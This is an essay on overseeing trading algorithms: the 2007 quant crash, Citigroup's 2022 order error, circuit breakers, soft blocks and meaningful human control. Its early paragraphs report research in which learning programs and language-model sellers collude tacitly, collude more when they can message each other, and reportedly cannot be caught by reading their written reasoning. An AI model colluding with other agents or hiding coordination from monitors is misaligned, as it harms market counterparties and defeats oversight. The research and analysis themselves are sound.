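The finance writer Brown (2025), in *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, objected that collusion means a secret agreement, and that Dou and colleagues deny any agreement, communication or intent in their paper. He has a point about the word. Dou and colleagues also acknowledge that competition law focuses on communication or shared intent, and so leaves this behaviour largely untouched. But the people on the other side of the trades lose the same money whether or not it is called collusion.

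I think the simplicity of the simulation is a bigger problem. Yang (2025), who discussed the paper at a workshop, said it studies what the algorithms do once their learning has stabilised, in a game that repeats forever. Real markets change, competitors come and go, and a firm is unlikely to let a program trade at random with its own money long enough to learn this way. In 2022 the Dutch supervisor found no trading programs that learned by trial and error, though Dou and colleagues note that the SEC has since approved a Nasdaq order type that does. The paper shows that firms could reach such profits without meaning to, but it does not show that any firm has. It had not passed peer review when it appeared, but in July 2025 the American Economic Review invited Dou and colleagues to revise and resubmit it.

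Researchers have since studied agents built on language models, which are already trained on text about prices and competition. *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions* (2025) used such agents as sellers in a market where buyers and sellers make offers continuously, as on an exchange. The sellers colluded more when they could message each other. The amount of collusion also varied with the model and with pressure from a boss or a regulator.

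It is unclear how far this would apply to trading firms. *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?* (2026) cites work on reinforcement learning and language-model agents in markets, including one paper arguing that collusion between AI agents is fragile and another arguing that people can't detect it by reading the agents' written reasoning. *How language model agents reshape price competition* (2026) cites a proposal to require certification before AI reasoning agents make market decisions. Certifying each agent alone would repeat the mistake in the worked model, so the test would have to put several agents in the same market.

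### Who could test them together?

A venue or a supervisor could run a joint test, or firms could run one in a shared simulator. A venue already has the connections and the matching rules, and could ask its members to run their programs in its test environment at the same time. But that test would cover only the venue's own market, and in the 2010 flash crash selling spread from futures in Chicago to shares in New York. A supervisor can look across markets but would need the programs, or at least information about how they behave. In a shared simulator, firms could keep their programs on their own machines and exchange only orders with an artificial market.

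Secrecy is the main obstacle to all three. Aldrich and colleagues noted that years after the 2010 crash, analysts still had no access to the specifications of the algorithms that had been trading. American firms fought hard against giving the CFTC their source code. Even in a simulator where firms exchange only orders, a rival could work out a firm's strategy from enough of them. A firm might therefore send a harmless version of its program, which would make the test worthless.

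The other obstacle is the number of combinations. A hundred programs form 4,950 pairs and 161,700 groups of three. Running all hundred at once avoids testing each combination separately, but the result would apply only to those versions in those conditions. If each program has forty material updates a year, the hundred together would have about 16 every trading day.

The worked model suggests a simpler approach that doesn't require any code. The supervisor could ask each firm how much its programs would sell in the minute after falls of 1%, 3% and 5%, add up the answers, and compare the total with what buyers usually take at those prices. No firm would see another's figures. This method depends on firms knowing their own answers, and it would miss loops that nobody thought to ask about, such as the fund's link to volume in 2010. It would still show that three programs at 0.3 are together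 close to the limit, which no single firm can see.

The Bank of England did something similar, with people instead of programs, in its system-wide exploratory scenario, finished in 2024. About 50 banks, insurers, funds and other firms told the Bank how they would respond to a severe market shock lasting ten days. The Bank combined the answers, revised the scenario and asked again. Some funds were counting on loans that banks did not plan to make in full, a mismatch that no firm's own stress test could have found. The exercise dealt with decisions that take hours or days, so it is little help in understanding a fall like the one in 2010, most of which took less than five minutes.

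### Circuit breakers

The usual reply is that nobody needs to predict how algorithms will interact if a circuit breaker can halt trading when prices move too far, whatever the cause. If trading halts after a 5p fall, four algorithms that would otherwise push the price down without limit have to wait, which gives buyers time to arrive. CME made this argument after the crash and asked for similar pauses in other markets. By then, the SEC had announced circuit breakers for every share in the S&P 500.

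I find the argument largely convincing for sudden crashes, because it doesn't depend on anyone knowing the programs. But a halt in one market can push selling into another, which is why CME wanted uniform rules. A visible threshold may also change how people trade as the price approaches it. In January 2016, China's new market-wide halts closed the market twice in four trading days. The markets regulator then suspended them and concluded that investors had hurried to sell before a halt.

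Trading halts also make programs act at the same moment. After a two-hour halt, forty copies of the uncapped slicing program would together try to sell about 960,000 shares of one company, so the exchange needs to reopen with an auction that can handle a rush of orders on one side.

A circuit breaker does not stop algorithms that have learned to limit their trading, because they move the price too little to trigger it. To detect them, a supervisor would need records from several firms, so that it could compare what each firm knew about a share's value with how much it traded.

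## Why did tested strategies fail together in August 2007?

In the week of 6 August 2007, some of America's most successful computer-driven hedge funds (lightly regulated funds for institutions and wealthy people) suffered record losses on strategies that had made money for years. The leading explanation is crowding: many funds held similar positions, so when one sold in a hurry, its sales pushed down the value of the others' holdings.

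### Why the funds looked safe

Most of the worst-hit funds ran market-neutral strategies, which aim to make money whether the market rises or falls. For example, a fund's ranking program might pick £100 million of shares to buy and £100 million to sell short. Selling short means borrowing shares, selling them and buying them back later, at a profit if the price has fallen. If the whole market drops 3%, the fund loses £3 million on the shares it owns and gains about £3 million on those it sold short. If the shares it bought do 1% better than those it sold short, it earns £1 million.

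These gaps are usually small, so funds use leverage to increase their returns. Leverage here means the total of both sides divided by the fund's own money. A fund with £100 million of its own has leverage of 2:1, and the £1 million is a return of 1%. A fund with only £25 million has leverage of 8:1 and a return of 4%. Leverage increases losses in the same proportion.

Funds keep their positions secret. Khandani and Lo (2007), in *What Happened to the Quants in August 2007?*, therefore simulated a simple strategy on thousands of American shares from January 1995 to August 2007. Each day it buys the previous day's losers and sells short the winners, in these proportions:

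w(i,t) = −(R(i,t−1) − R(m,t−1)) / N

Here w(i,t) is the amount of share *i* to hold on day *t*, R(i,t−1) is the share's return the day before, R(m,t−1) is the average return of all the shares that day, and *N* is the number of shares. Suppose there are three shares, and yesterday they returned +4%, −1% and −3%, an average of zero. With £100 million on each side, the strategy sells short £100 million of the first and buys £25 million of the second and £75 million of the third. If a tenth of each move reverses today, it earns £650,000. If each share instead moves in the same direction again by a tenth as much, it loses £650,000.

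The strategy makes money by buying from people whose rush to sell temporarily pushes prices down. It loses money when prices keep moving in the same direction for days, as they do when someone sells a large portfolio in stages, so its losses are a good sign of such sales.

In simulation, the strategy's average daily return was positive in every year. Its returns were also calm in August 1998, when Russia defaulted on its debt and Long-Term Capital Management, a large hedge fund, came close to collapse, so a backtest that included the worst hedge fund crisis of the decade would have been reassuring.

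But the average return fell from 1.38% a day in 1995 to 0.57% in 1998 and 0.13% in 2007. These figures ignore trading costs, which would have made the 1995 return unattainable. Competition and better technology probably explain much of the decline. A fund with 2:1 leverage in 1998 would have needed almost 9:1 in 2007 to earn the same return.

### The week of 6 August

The trouble began outside the stock market. Losses on American sub-prime mortgages (home loans to risky borrowers) had brought down two Bear Stearns funds in June, and by July they were spreading through the credit markets. These are the simulated strategy's returns for the following weeks' worst days, first at 2:1 and then at 8:1, roughly the leverage it would have needed in 2006:

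| Day | What happened | Return at 2:1 | Return at 8:1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday 6 August | Heavy selling in shares that computer-driven funds favoured, until about 1 p.m. | about +0.5% | about +2% |
| Tuesday 7 August | Losses began, while the main American share index rose | −1.16% | −4.64% |
| Wednesday 8 August | Losses spread to every group of shares | −2.83% | −11.33% |
| Thursday 9 August | Funds cut their positions, and the S&P 500 fell 2.95% | −2.86% | −11.43% |
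| Friday 10 August | Prices sprang back | +5.92% | +23.67% |
| Whole week | | −0.43% | −1.72% |

Monday's return is the figure that the weekly total implies. Anyone who looked only at the week's result would have seen nothing unusual.

Real funds did worse. According to press reports that Khandani and Lo collected, one Highbridge fund had lost 18% for the month by Wednesday, and a Goldman Sachs fund lost more than 30% in the week. Goldman's chief financial officer, David Viniar, spoke of "25-standard deviation moves, several days in a row".

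The simulated strategy's loss from Tuesday to Thursday was 7.6 standard deviations, based on its 2006 volatility. If returns were normally distributed, a loss that large would occur in about one in 68 trillion three-day periods. It is far more likely that returns were not normally distributed. Khandani and Lo made the same objection to remarks like Viniar's.

### The unwind hypothesis

Khandani and Lo proposed that one or more large market-neutral portfolios were sold very quickly, probably because the owner had lost money on credit investments and needed cash. Shares were the easiest thing to sell. Closing these positions lowered the prices of shares that similar funds owned and raised the prices of those they had sold short. Those funds then cut their positions to limit their losses, which moved prices further. This is the same feedback as in the worked model in the last section, except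 that losses triggered the selling instead of a rule.

The funds held similar shares because their programs were developed using the same historical data. The programs looked for the same known patterns, such as the tendency of cheap shares to do well, and many funds used the same commercial software to measure risk. But similar holdings could make funds lose money together whether or not their strategies were good. Khandani and Lo imagined several large funds that buy every share with an odd identification number and sell short every share with an even one. If one fund closed its positions quickly, the others would lose money, even though the rule is meaningless.

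Several facts fit the hypothesis. The strategy's losses were largest in mid-sized companies, where such funds had most reason to trade because the biggest companies offered little profit and the smallest were too hard to trade in bulk. The strategy also rebounded, whereas prices would probably have stayed at their new levels if investors had changed their minds about what the companies were worth. Bad luck in choosing a backtest is a poor explanation too, because the strategy's steady gains resumed after the dip.

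### Evidence from individual trades

Khandani and Lo (2008) examined about 805 million trades from July to September 2007 in a second paper also titled *What Happened To The Quants In August 2007?* They built five portfolios from well-known stock rankings. Three of the rankings compared a company's share price with its accounts, and two followed recent rises in its price or earnings. Before July, the rankings never explained more than 5% of the differences in how heavily people traded each share, but in early August they explained more than 10%.

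The trades also suggest that the selling started before the week of 6 August. On Wednesday 1 August, portfolios built on the rankings moved abruptly at about 10:45 a.m. and returned to normal by about 11:30. A longer wave began when the market opened on Monday 6 August.

Khandani and Lo simulated a faster version of the contrarian strategy that trades every five minutes, to see how traders who stand ready to buy and sell immediately were faring. It earned between 0.04% and 0.07% per trade on the first three days of August. It lost slightly the following Monday and Tuesday, then lost 0.19% per trade on Wednesday. They infer that some hedge funds that had been acting as market makers pulled out that day. Unlike the exchanges' official market makers, these funds had no duty to keep trading.

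The evidence that market makers withdrew is weaker than the evidence for the selling. By one estimate in the paper, a $5,000 trade on 26 July moved prices as much as a $353,000 trade had on 2 July. The difference is so large mainly because the formula uses the logarithm of a trade's value, and the underlying coefficient rose by only about half. The same measure jumped most sharply on 10 August, two days after the market makers supposedly left.

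### What nobody observed

Khandani and Lo did not see any fund's positions, trading records or loans. They inferred the seller's identity, the forced sale and the departure of the market makers from prices and volumes. They called their account tentative and asked readers to be sceptical. In 2007 they wrote that some people in the industry already knew what had happened, but a year later they doubted this, because each participant may have seen only its own part of the events.

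They also offered another explanation of how the selling began. Several managers, worried by the credit markets, might each have decided to reduce their leverage a little, without realising how many others held the same shares. In that case nobody was forced to sell at first, but both explanations involve crowding.

Researchers at investment banks reached similar conclusions within days. Goldman Sachs Asset Management found the same pattern in Japan, Britain and the rest of Europe, which suggests the selling extended well beyond American shares. Its researchers said there were no clear warning signs. Rothman, another analyst, blamed a rush to cut leverage when there were too few buyers, and argued that risk models had understated the danger because they ignored the effect of funds using similar models.

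### Cutting positions or holding on

Suppose four funds each start the week with £25 million of their own money and £100 million on each side, and earn the simulated strategy's returns. They differ only in how they respond to the losses:

| Response | Result for the week | Share of the fund's own money |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps its positions the same size all week | −£0.4 million | −1.7% |
| Adjusts its positions every evening to keep leverage at 8:1 | −£1.4 million | −5.5% |
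| Halves its positions on Wednesday evening | −£2.0 million | −7.8% |
| Closes everything on Thursday evening | −£6.4 million | −25.4% |

The fund that kept its positions did best, but it needed a patient lender. By Thursday evening it had £18.65 million left to support £200 million of positions, so its leverage had risen to nearly 11:1 although nobody had decided to raise it. A lender could reasonably have demanded that the fund reduce its leverage.

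It also depended on Friday going well. If Friday had repeated Thursday, the fund would have lost 37% of its money and its manager would have looked reckless. Most risk rules require cutting after a loss, and each fund had good reason to do it. Khandani and Lo called the cuts prudent, but also disastrous because so many funds made them at once. The table understates the damage because it omits the cost of selling into a falling market and the effect of each fund's sales on the other three.

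### What a sign-off could have caught

Reviewers did not know how much of the same shares other funds held. A reviewer could have read every line of the program for one of these strategies, tested it thoroughly and authorised it correctly, and it would still have lost money that week. Nothing in the evidence points to a coding fault.

An approver could at least have asked what would happen if they sold. Suppose the fund's position in each share equals 4% of a day's trading, and *n* other funds with the same positions all sell in one day while this one holds. If the share's daily volatility is 1%, the square-root law puts the price move at 1% × √(0.04*n*). The fund loses on both sides, so at 8:1 leverage its loss is:

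8 × 1% × √(0.04n) = 1.6% × √n

The loss is 1.6% of the fund's money with one seller, about 5% with ten and about 10% with forty. The calculation takes a minute, but no document inside the firm contains *n*, the number of sellers. The approver would have to guess it, then decide whether the fund could survive if the guess was wrong.

Backtests also covered only one market regime, meaning a period in which prices follow a fairly stable pattern. For twelve years, small moves in share prices relative to one another had tended to reverse, but for three days in August 2007 they continued. The testers could have simulated that change by making each day's relative moves continue into the next, much as they might simulate a trading halt for the slicing program.

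If a fund raised its leverage from 2:1 towards 9:1 to make up for shrinking profits, the clearest warning was in its own records, which would have shown each increase. A firm could treat every such increase as a material change that needs new approval, and consider the fall in profits as part of the evidence. At 4:1, the simulated strategy would have been down about 13% by Thursday evening instead of 25%.

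Lower leverage reduces losses in a bad week, but until then a fund that halves its leverage halves its return, and its investors may move to a rival that takes more risk. Khandani and Lo thought that even an agreement among funds to reduce leverage would fail, because each fund would gain by breaking it.

### Ways to measure crowding

Firms now have better estimates of what others hold. The most direct estimates come from prime brokers, the banks that lend money and shares to hedge funds and can therefore see their positions. Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley regularly report what their clients as a group are buying and selling. Each bank sees only its own clients, and a fund may use several banks.

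Analysts can also estimate a fund's exposure from its returns. If a fund usually loses 0.5% when a basket of popular shares loses 1%, it probably holds many of those shares, or others that move with them. A third method is to look for signs of shared strategies in market data, as Khandani and Lo did when they measured how well the rankings explained trading.

None of these gives the time needed to sell a position. Suppose ten funds each own 2 million shares of a company in which 5 million change hands a day, and sellers can account for a tenth of that volume without moving the price much. One fund selling alone could finish in four days, but all ten selling at once would need 40. A position can look easy to sell in each fund's risk report and be very hard to sell when the other funds are selling too.

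### Losses in summer 2025

From June to late July 2025, computer-driven share funds lost money almost daily in a calm, rising market. MSCI's *Unraveling Summer 2025’s Quant Fund Wobble* reports that Goldman Sachs put the loss at 4.2%, while American shares rose about 8%. MSCI, which sells risk models to investors, found unusual correlations between the patterns these funds trade on, and thought funds leaving crowded positions might explain them.

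Reuters (2025) described a short squeeze as part of the mechanism. When the price of a heavily shorted share rises, funds buy it back to limit their losses, and their buying raises the price further. The recovery was slower than in 2007. Hedgeweek (2025) reported that funds regained about 30% of July's losses in the last week of the month. Goldman put the month's loss at about 2% for market-neutral and stock-picking computer-driven funds. Hedge funds as a whole gained 1.1%, according to *Hedge funds gain 1.1% in July, event-driven strategies lead* (2025), so a general market problem is an unlikely cause.

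MSCI made its diagnosis after the losses, so it is evidence about their cause but doesn't show that the measure gave a warning. Crowded trades reversed again in October 2025. Hedgeweek reported that computer-driven funds had lost 1.7% so far that month, and that one large Renaissance Technologies fund had lost about 15% by 10 October.

### Did the measures warn anyone in 2026?

The best example of a warning is from July 2026. PivotalPath, which compiles hedge fund indices, found that one group of managers had entered the month with historically high exposure to crowded trades. A basket of those trades then fell 10.6%. Institutional Investor reported that the managers' index fell by close to the 9% that PivotalPath's models had projected for a selloff. A firm could have used that projection to decide how much to hold, but the projection gave no date for a selloff. PivotalPath also made the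 comparison between the projected and actual losses itself.

Computer-driven funds were losing money at about the same time. According to CNA's *AI selloff drives quant funds' worst performance since August* (2026), their gains for the year shrank from 14.4% to 10.8% between 22 June and early July, partly because they had bet against some of the most crowded parts of the market. On 22 July a Goldman Sachs analyst said hedge funds' record selling of technology shares looked more like a "healthy reset" than a loss of confidence in AI companies.

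Six days later, stock-picking, computer-driven and multi-strategy funds all fell more than 0.8% on the same day. Goldman's data show three such days in 2026, the last on 15 October, and none between the Covid pandemic and the end of 2025, according to *Hedge Fund Stock Pickers Lost 2.9% in a Week* (2026). This suggests that the three kinds of fund had come to hold more of the same investments. It could also reflect more volatile markets, since larger price moves make a 0.8% fall more likely.

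By October the crowding was well known, yet supposedly independent strategies still lost money together. The head of Engineers Gate, a computer-driven fund, wrote to clients that funds running many different strategies keep rushing out of the same positions in times of stress, according to cash.ch's *Marktchaos* (2026). Goldman judged that hedge funds' selling had added to the market's fall that autumn, as Dagens PS's *Hedgefonderna blöder efter börsraset* reported.

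A firm can use these measures to hold less of a crowded position before trouble starts. They are much less useful as a signal to exit, because a prime broker's clients receive the same figures at about the same time. If they all sell when the reading is high, their selling could set off the unwind.

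## Did approving each order give better control?

A fund's managers could not have learned from any internal approval, whether of a program or of each order, how many other funds would sell in August 2007. A fair judgement of program approval therefore depends on how well approving each order would work at today's scale, and on how people behave when a firm still asks them to confirm an order.

### What it would cost

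If a firm sends a million orders a day and a person spends five seconds approving each one, the approvals take nearly 1,400 hours a day. That would require about 174 people on eight-hour shifts, each approving 5,760 orders a day without a break. At £60,000 a year each, they would cost more than £10 million a year.

The fund's sale of 100,000 shares would need only 500 approvals, about 42 minutes of work spread over the day. Each five-second delay would do the fund little harm, because the price is about as likely to rise as to fall in that time. The delay would do much more harm to a firm that continuously quotes prices. When the market moved, its old quotes would stay open until a clerk approved the new ones, and faster traders would trade against them at the outdated prices.

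Orders also come in bursts. In May 2021 a program at the London broker of Citigroup, an American bank, sent about 600 orders a second for one client, and more than a million in all, according to the PRA's *Final Notice* (2024). A software bug had switched off the check for duplicate orders. Approving the orders as they came would have taken 3,000 people. A few clerks would have stopped the burst because they couldn't keep up, but a limit on messages per second does the same.

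### Citigroup's error of 2 May 2022

The same broker had a more expensive accident a year later, and this time a person confirmed the orders. The FCA's *Final Notice* (2024) describes it almost minute by minute.

A client had asked to sell futures on a world share index, and a trader wanted to offset part of the broker's risk by selling $58 million of European shares. The order-entry screen accepted either a value in dollars or a number of index units, and the trader typed 58 million into the box for units. Each unit was worth more than $7,600, so the basket came to $444 billion of shares in 349 companies.

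The trader did check the total. The field they looked at normally multiplied the units by the index price, but the price feed was down and the software used −1 instead. The screen showed −58,000,000, which was the number the trader expected for a sale. Other fields on the screen showed the correct value. The basket then met these checks:

| Check | Who or what made it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| One pop-up box with 711 warnings, 18 of them visible without scrolling | The trader | Overrode every warning that a trader could override |
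| Limits in the order-entry system | Software | Blocked 58 orders worth $248 billion |
| Final confirmation, showing a total of about $196 billion | The trader | Clicked OK |
| Checks on arrival in the trading system | Software | Refused 7 orders worth $7 billion |
| Controls during trading | Software | Suspended 242 orders worth $163 billion |
| 284 alerts about large orders | Monitoring staff | Did not escalate them |

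Software stopped about $418 billion of the $444 billion, or 94%. The trader had three chances to stop the basket before trading began and let it through each time. The trader also discovered the mistake, about ten minutes later, after seeing an unexpected position in a risk system. By the time the trader had cancelled the orders, the broker had sold $1.4 billion of shares, 24 times the intended amount. An index of European shares fell by just over 4% within five minutes of the first sales, and the broker lost $48 million.

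The FCA and the PRA both thought the main gap was the lack of an automatic limit on the total value of a basket. Citigroup's New York desk had used such a limit since 2013. In 2022 it was $4 billion, which would have stopped the whole basket. But that was still 69 times the size of the intended trade, so an order with one extra zero would have passed.

The FCA fined the broker £27,766,200 and the PRA fined it £33,880,000, both after a 30% discount for settling. The FCA started from 15% of the revenue that the desks using the order-entry system had earned since May 2013, when New York got its limit. It then cut the figure by 45%, partly because the broker had repaired its controls. The barristers' chambers 11KBW (2024) called the case the PRA's first enforcement action under its algorithmic trading rules.

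This is one accident, and the trader was confirming their own order. A second person, who didn't have the figure 58 million in mind, might have asked why anyone was selling $196 billion of shares. Regulators write notices about the errors that people miss, and there is no count of the mistakes that the same pop-up caught. According to the PRA, Citigroup's internal auditors had reported in 2020 that managers of share trading didn't review whether traders' overrides were appropriate.

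### Hard blocks and soft blocks

The limits that stopped 58 orders were hard blocks, and the warnings that the trader dismissed were soft blocks. ESMA describes a hard block as a limit that a trader can't get round by changing it or by splitting the order. ESMA reads RTS 6 as requiring firms that trade by algorithm to have hard blocks. A soft block has a lower threshold. It holds the order and alerts the trader, who may then send it anyway. ESMA strongly recommends soft blocks but doesn't require them.

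People now approve individual orders only when a soft block stops them. If one order in a thousand triggers a soft block, a firm that sends a million orders a day has 1,000 to examine. Spending two minutes on each takes about 33 hours, roughly a day's work for four people, and gives each order 24 times as long as a five-second check would.

Approving each order gives control only if traders read the warnings. In November 2020 a Citigroup trader closed a pop-up warning that traders often saw because of problems with prices and market data. This time there was a real fault, because a software release had wrongly applied the price limits for clients' orders to the bank's own orders. Nobody had told the desk about the release. The loss was small, but the same pop-up failed as a control again eighteen months later.

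ESMA recommends that overriding a soft block should take some active effort, such as entering the order's details again. How well this works depends largely on which details are re-entered. Retyping 58 million into the same box would not have stopped Citigroup's basket, but a system that asked for the value in dollars and compared it with its own total would have found a mismatch between 58 million and 196 billion. Citigroup's basket also triggered 646 soft blocks, and ESMA wants repeated soft blocks to alert monitoring staff.

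### Why approving the program can be stronger

In five seconds, a person can notice a price with an extra zero, but can't work out why a program proposed a sale. *Human–machine coordination in mixed traffic as a problem of Meaningful Human Control*, a study of automated driving, describes the general difficulty that people have too little time and only partial information, and tend to accept passively whatever an automated system proposes.

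A review of a program that splits large orders into smaller ones can take three weeks. A developer, a risk manager and a trader who has worked through a trading halt can each look for a different weakness, and their questions and the answers stay on file. When someone approves a single order by clicking OK, the record shows that they approved it but not why.

The reviewers' decision before release applies to every order. With a cap of 600 shares in the code, no order exceeds 600, however late in the day it is. A clerk who spots 99 of every 100 oversized orders would miss ten if a fault produced a thousand. Some faults don't show in any single order. A clerk would probably have approved every purchase by the program with the reversed sign, but a reviewer could have caught the mistake in one test run.

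Consistency does harm when an algorithm's rule is wrong, because the algorithm repeats the mistake for every client. Clerks make scattered mistakes, so one oversight by a reviewer can do more damage than many by clerks.

### What the approver does not see

An order depends on the program, but also on its instructions, its settings, the market data and what other traders do. The FCA found that the program that sold shares for Citigroup performed as the broker expected, given an instruction to sell $189 billion.

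The same broker also had problems with settings and data. One control suspended trading in a share if its price moved too far from its level when the order began. In March 2020, when the pandemic made markets volatile, staff raised the threshold from 5% to 15%, and nobody reviewed the new limit until after the accident. In another system, which quotes prices to clients, traders changed the maximum trade size about 985 times between January 2020 and February 2021 without the approval that the firm's policy required. According to the PRA, they didn't know they needed it. The missing price feed produced the misleading −58,000,000 and also left the warning about the basket's total value without a figure.

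Someone who had approved the selling program would have seen none of this. *Nine Challenges in Modern Algorithmic Trading and Controls* (2021) discusses where the trading system stores a limit, using $128 million as an example. If the number is in a separate database, a reviewer who reads only the code approves the limit without knowing its size.

A firm can require sign-off for settings as well as code, and it can make its programs reject missing data. The PRA criticised Citigroup for testing its systems one at a time and never following a trade through all of them. A test that sent a mistyped order through the whole chain with the price feed switched off would have closely resembled the accident.

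Other traders' reactions are harder to include in a test, because they come only after the sign-off. A person approving orders one by one can at least see the current market, but this view can be misleading too. While the broker's orders were going out, the staff covering its monitoring desk were calling other desks and reading the news to find out why prices were falling.

### Two conditions for meaningful control

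Philosophers and lawyers have had a similar dispute about autonomous weapons. Some hold that a person must decide on each attack shortly before it happens. Others think a commander can keep control by following a proper procedure before launching a weapon that selects its own targets. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) proposed two conditions for settling such questions and also applied them to self-driving cars.

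They argue that someone who presses a button whenever a light comes on takes part in the process but has no real control. Citigroup's trader came close to this. Under the paper's tracking condition, a system must respond to the human reasons that matter in the circumstances. Under its tracing condition, at least one person who designs or uses the system must understand what it can do and recognise that others may hold them responsible for its effects.

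Neither condition requires a person to act at the moment of each decision, so approving a program can count as control. *Realising Meaningful Human Control Over Automated Driving Systems* describes control in terms of how closely a system's behaviour varies with its controllers' reasons, whereas engineers usually think of it as how directly people operate the system. But Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven don't accept that existing procedures are enough, since a commander can follow all of them and still misjudge the weapon.

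### Does the program respond to the right reasons?

The fund wants a price close to the market's average and doesn't want to disturb trading. On an ordinary day, the uncapped slicing program achieves both by responding to the backlog of shares. After a two-hour halt, the fund needs small orders, but the program responds to the backlog by sending one for 24,000 shares.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven illustrate this with software that learned to tell wolves from huskies in photographs. It did well because most of the wolves stood in snow, and it was relying on the snow. A good record is therefore weak evidence of tracking. Reviewers have to change the facts that matter, by simulating a trading halt or removing half the buyers, and see whether the orders change as the fund would want. A clerk has an advantage because one who knows that prices are unsettled after a halt may refuse an order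 that no tester thought of.

Kozlovski (2025) argues in *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control* that the reasons people weigh may not favour any single action. After a halt, selling quickly protects the fund against a further fall, while selling slowly moves the price less, and a careful trader could defend either. No test can then show that the program chose correctly. The broker can still ask the fund how urgent the sale is, put the answer into the instruction and test whether the program follows it. But RTS 6 requires the broker to avoid disorderly trading, whatever the fund prefers.

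A more practical problem is that the two conditions are vague. *Meaningful human control* (2021) noted that nobody had yet specified the general properties a system would need to meet them. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that people must decide how reliable a system needs to be for each purpose. A trading firm can set that level in its specification, for example by requiring that no order exceed 600 shares in any of 500 staged halts.

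Tracking also doesn't require the reasons to be good. A program that a firm designed to mislead other traders would meet the condition if it did so reliably.

### Can someone who understands it answer for it?

A release can fail the tracing condition even when every box on its form has a name in it. The developer of the uncapped rule knows unsold shares pile up, but assumes the trading desk will deal with any trouble. The person who signs knows they are answerable, but believes the program only ever sells about 200 shares a minute. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe the same gap between programmers, who know a weapon's limits but don't feel responsible for its use, and commanders, who feel responsible but overestimate the weapon.

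Since RTS 6 doesn't require the person who authorises a release to understand it, a lawful signature may not satisfy tracing. Kozlovski similarly argues that after an accident with a self-driving car, arbitrarily naming a safety driver or an engineer as responsible isn't enough, because that person also needs suitable training and a practical way to act. A clerk who approves orders one by one can stop each order, but usually doesn't understand the program that sends them.

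Tracing can be achieved in a large bank even if nobody there understands every system an order passes through. *Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science* (2026), which adapts the theory to scientific research, emphasises that only some of the people involved have to meet the conditions. But in the 2018 version, one person must have both the understanding and the sense of responsibility, so a developer who understands the system and a manager who signs off on it don't together meet the requirement.

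The theory leaves open how much that person must understand. Kozlovski notes that they might need to know only how the system typically behaves, or they might need expert knowledge of its inner logic. Anyone who can read the slicing program can understand its logic, but nobody can do this for a neural network with a million weights, so the signer has to rely on knowing how the network behaves. Typical behaviour is a poor guide to what happens after a halt, so the signer should at least know which conditions the testers tried and which they left out.

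How much a signer can understand also depends on how the firm presents the evidence. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven think users should check beforehand that a system will let them do their duty, and that designers should not make this check unduly difficult. In Citigroup's pop-up, 693 of the 711 warnings were below the edge of the box. A signer would have just as much trouble with a 400-page release file that first mentioned a missing halt test on page 312.
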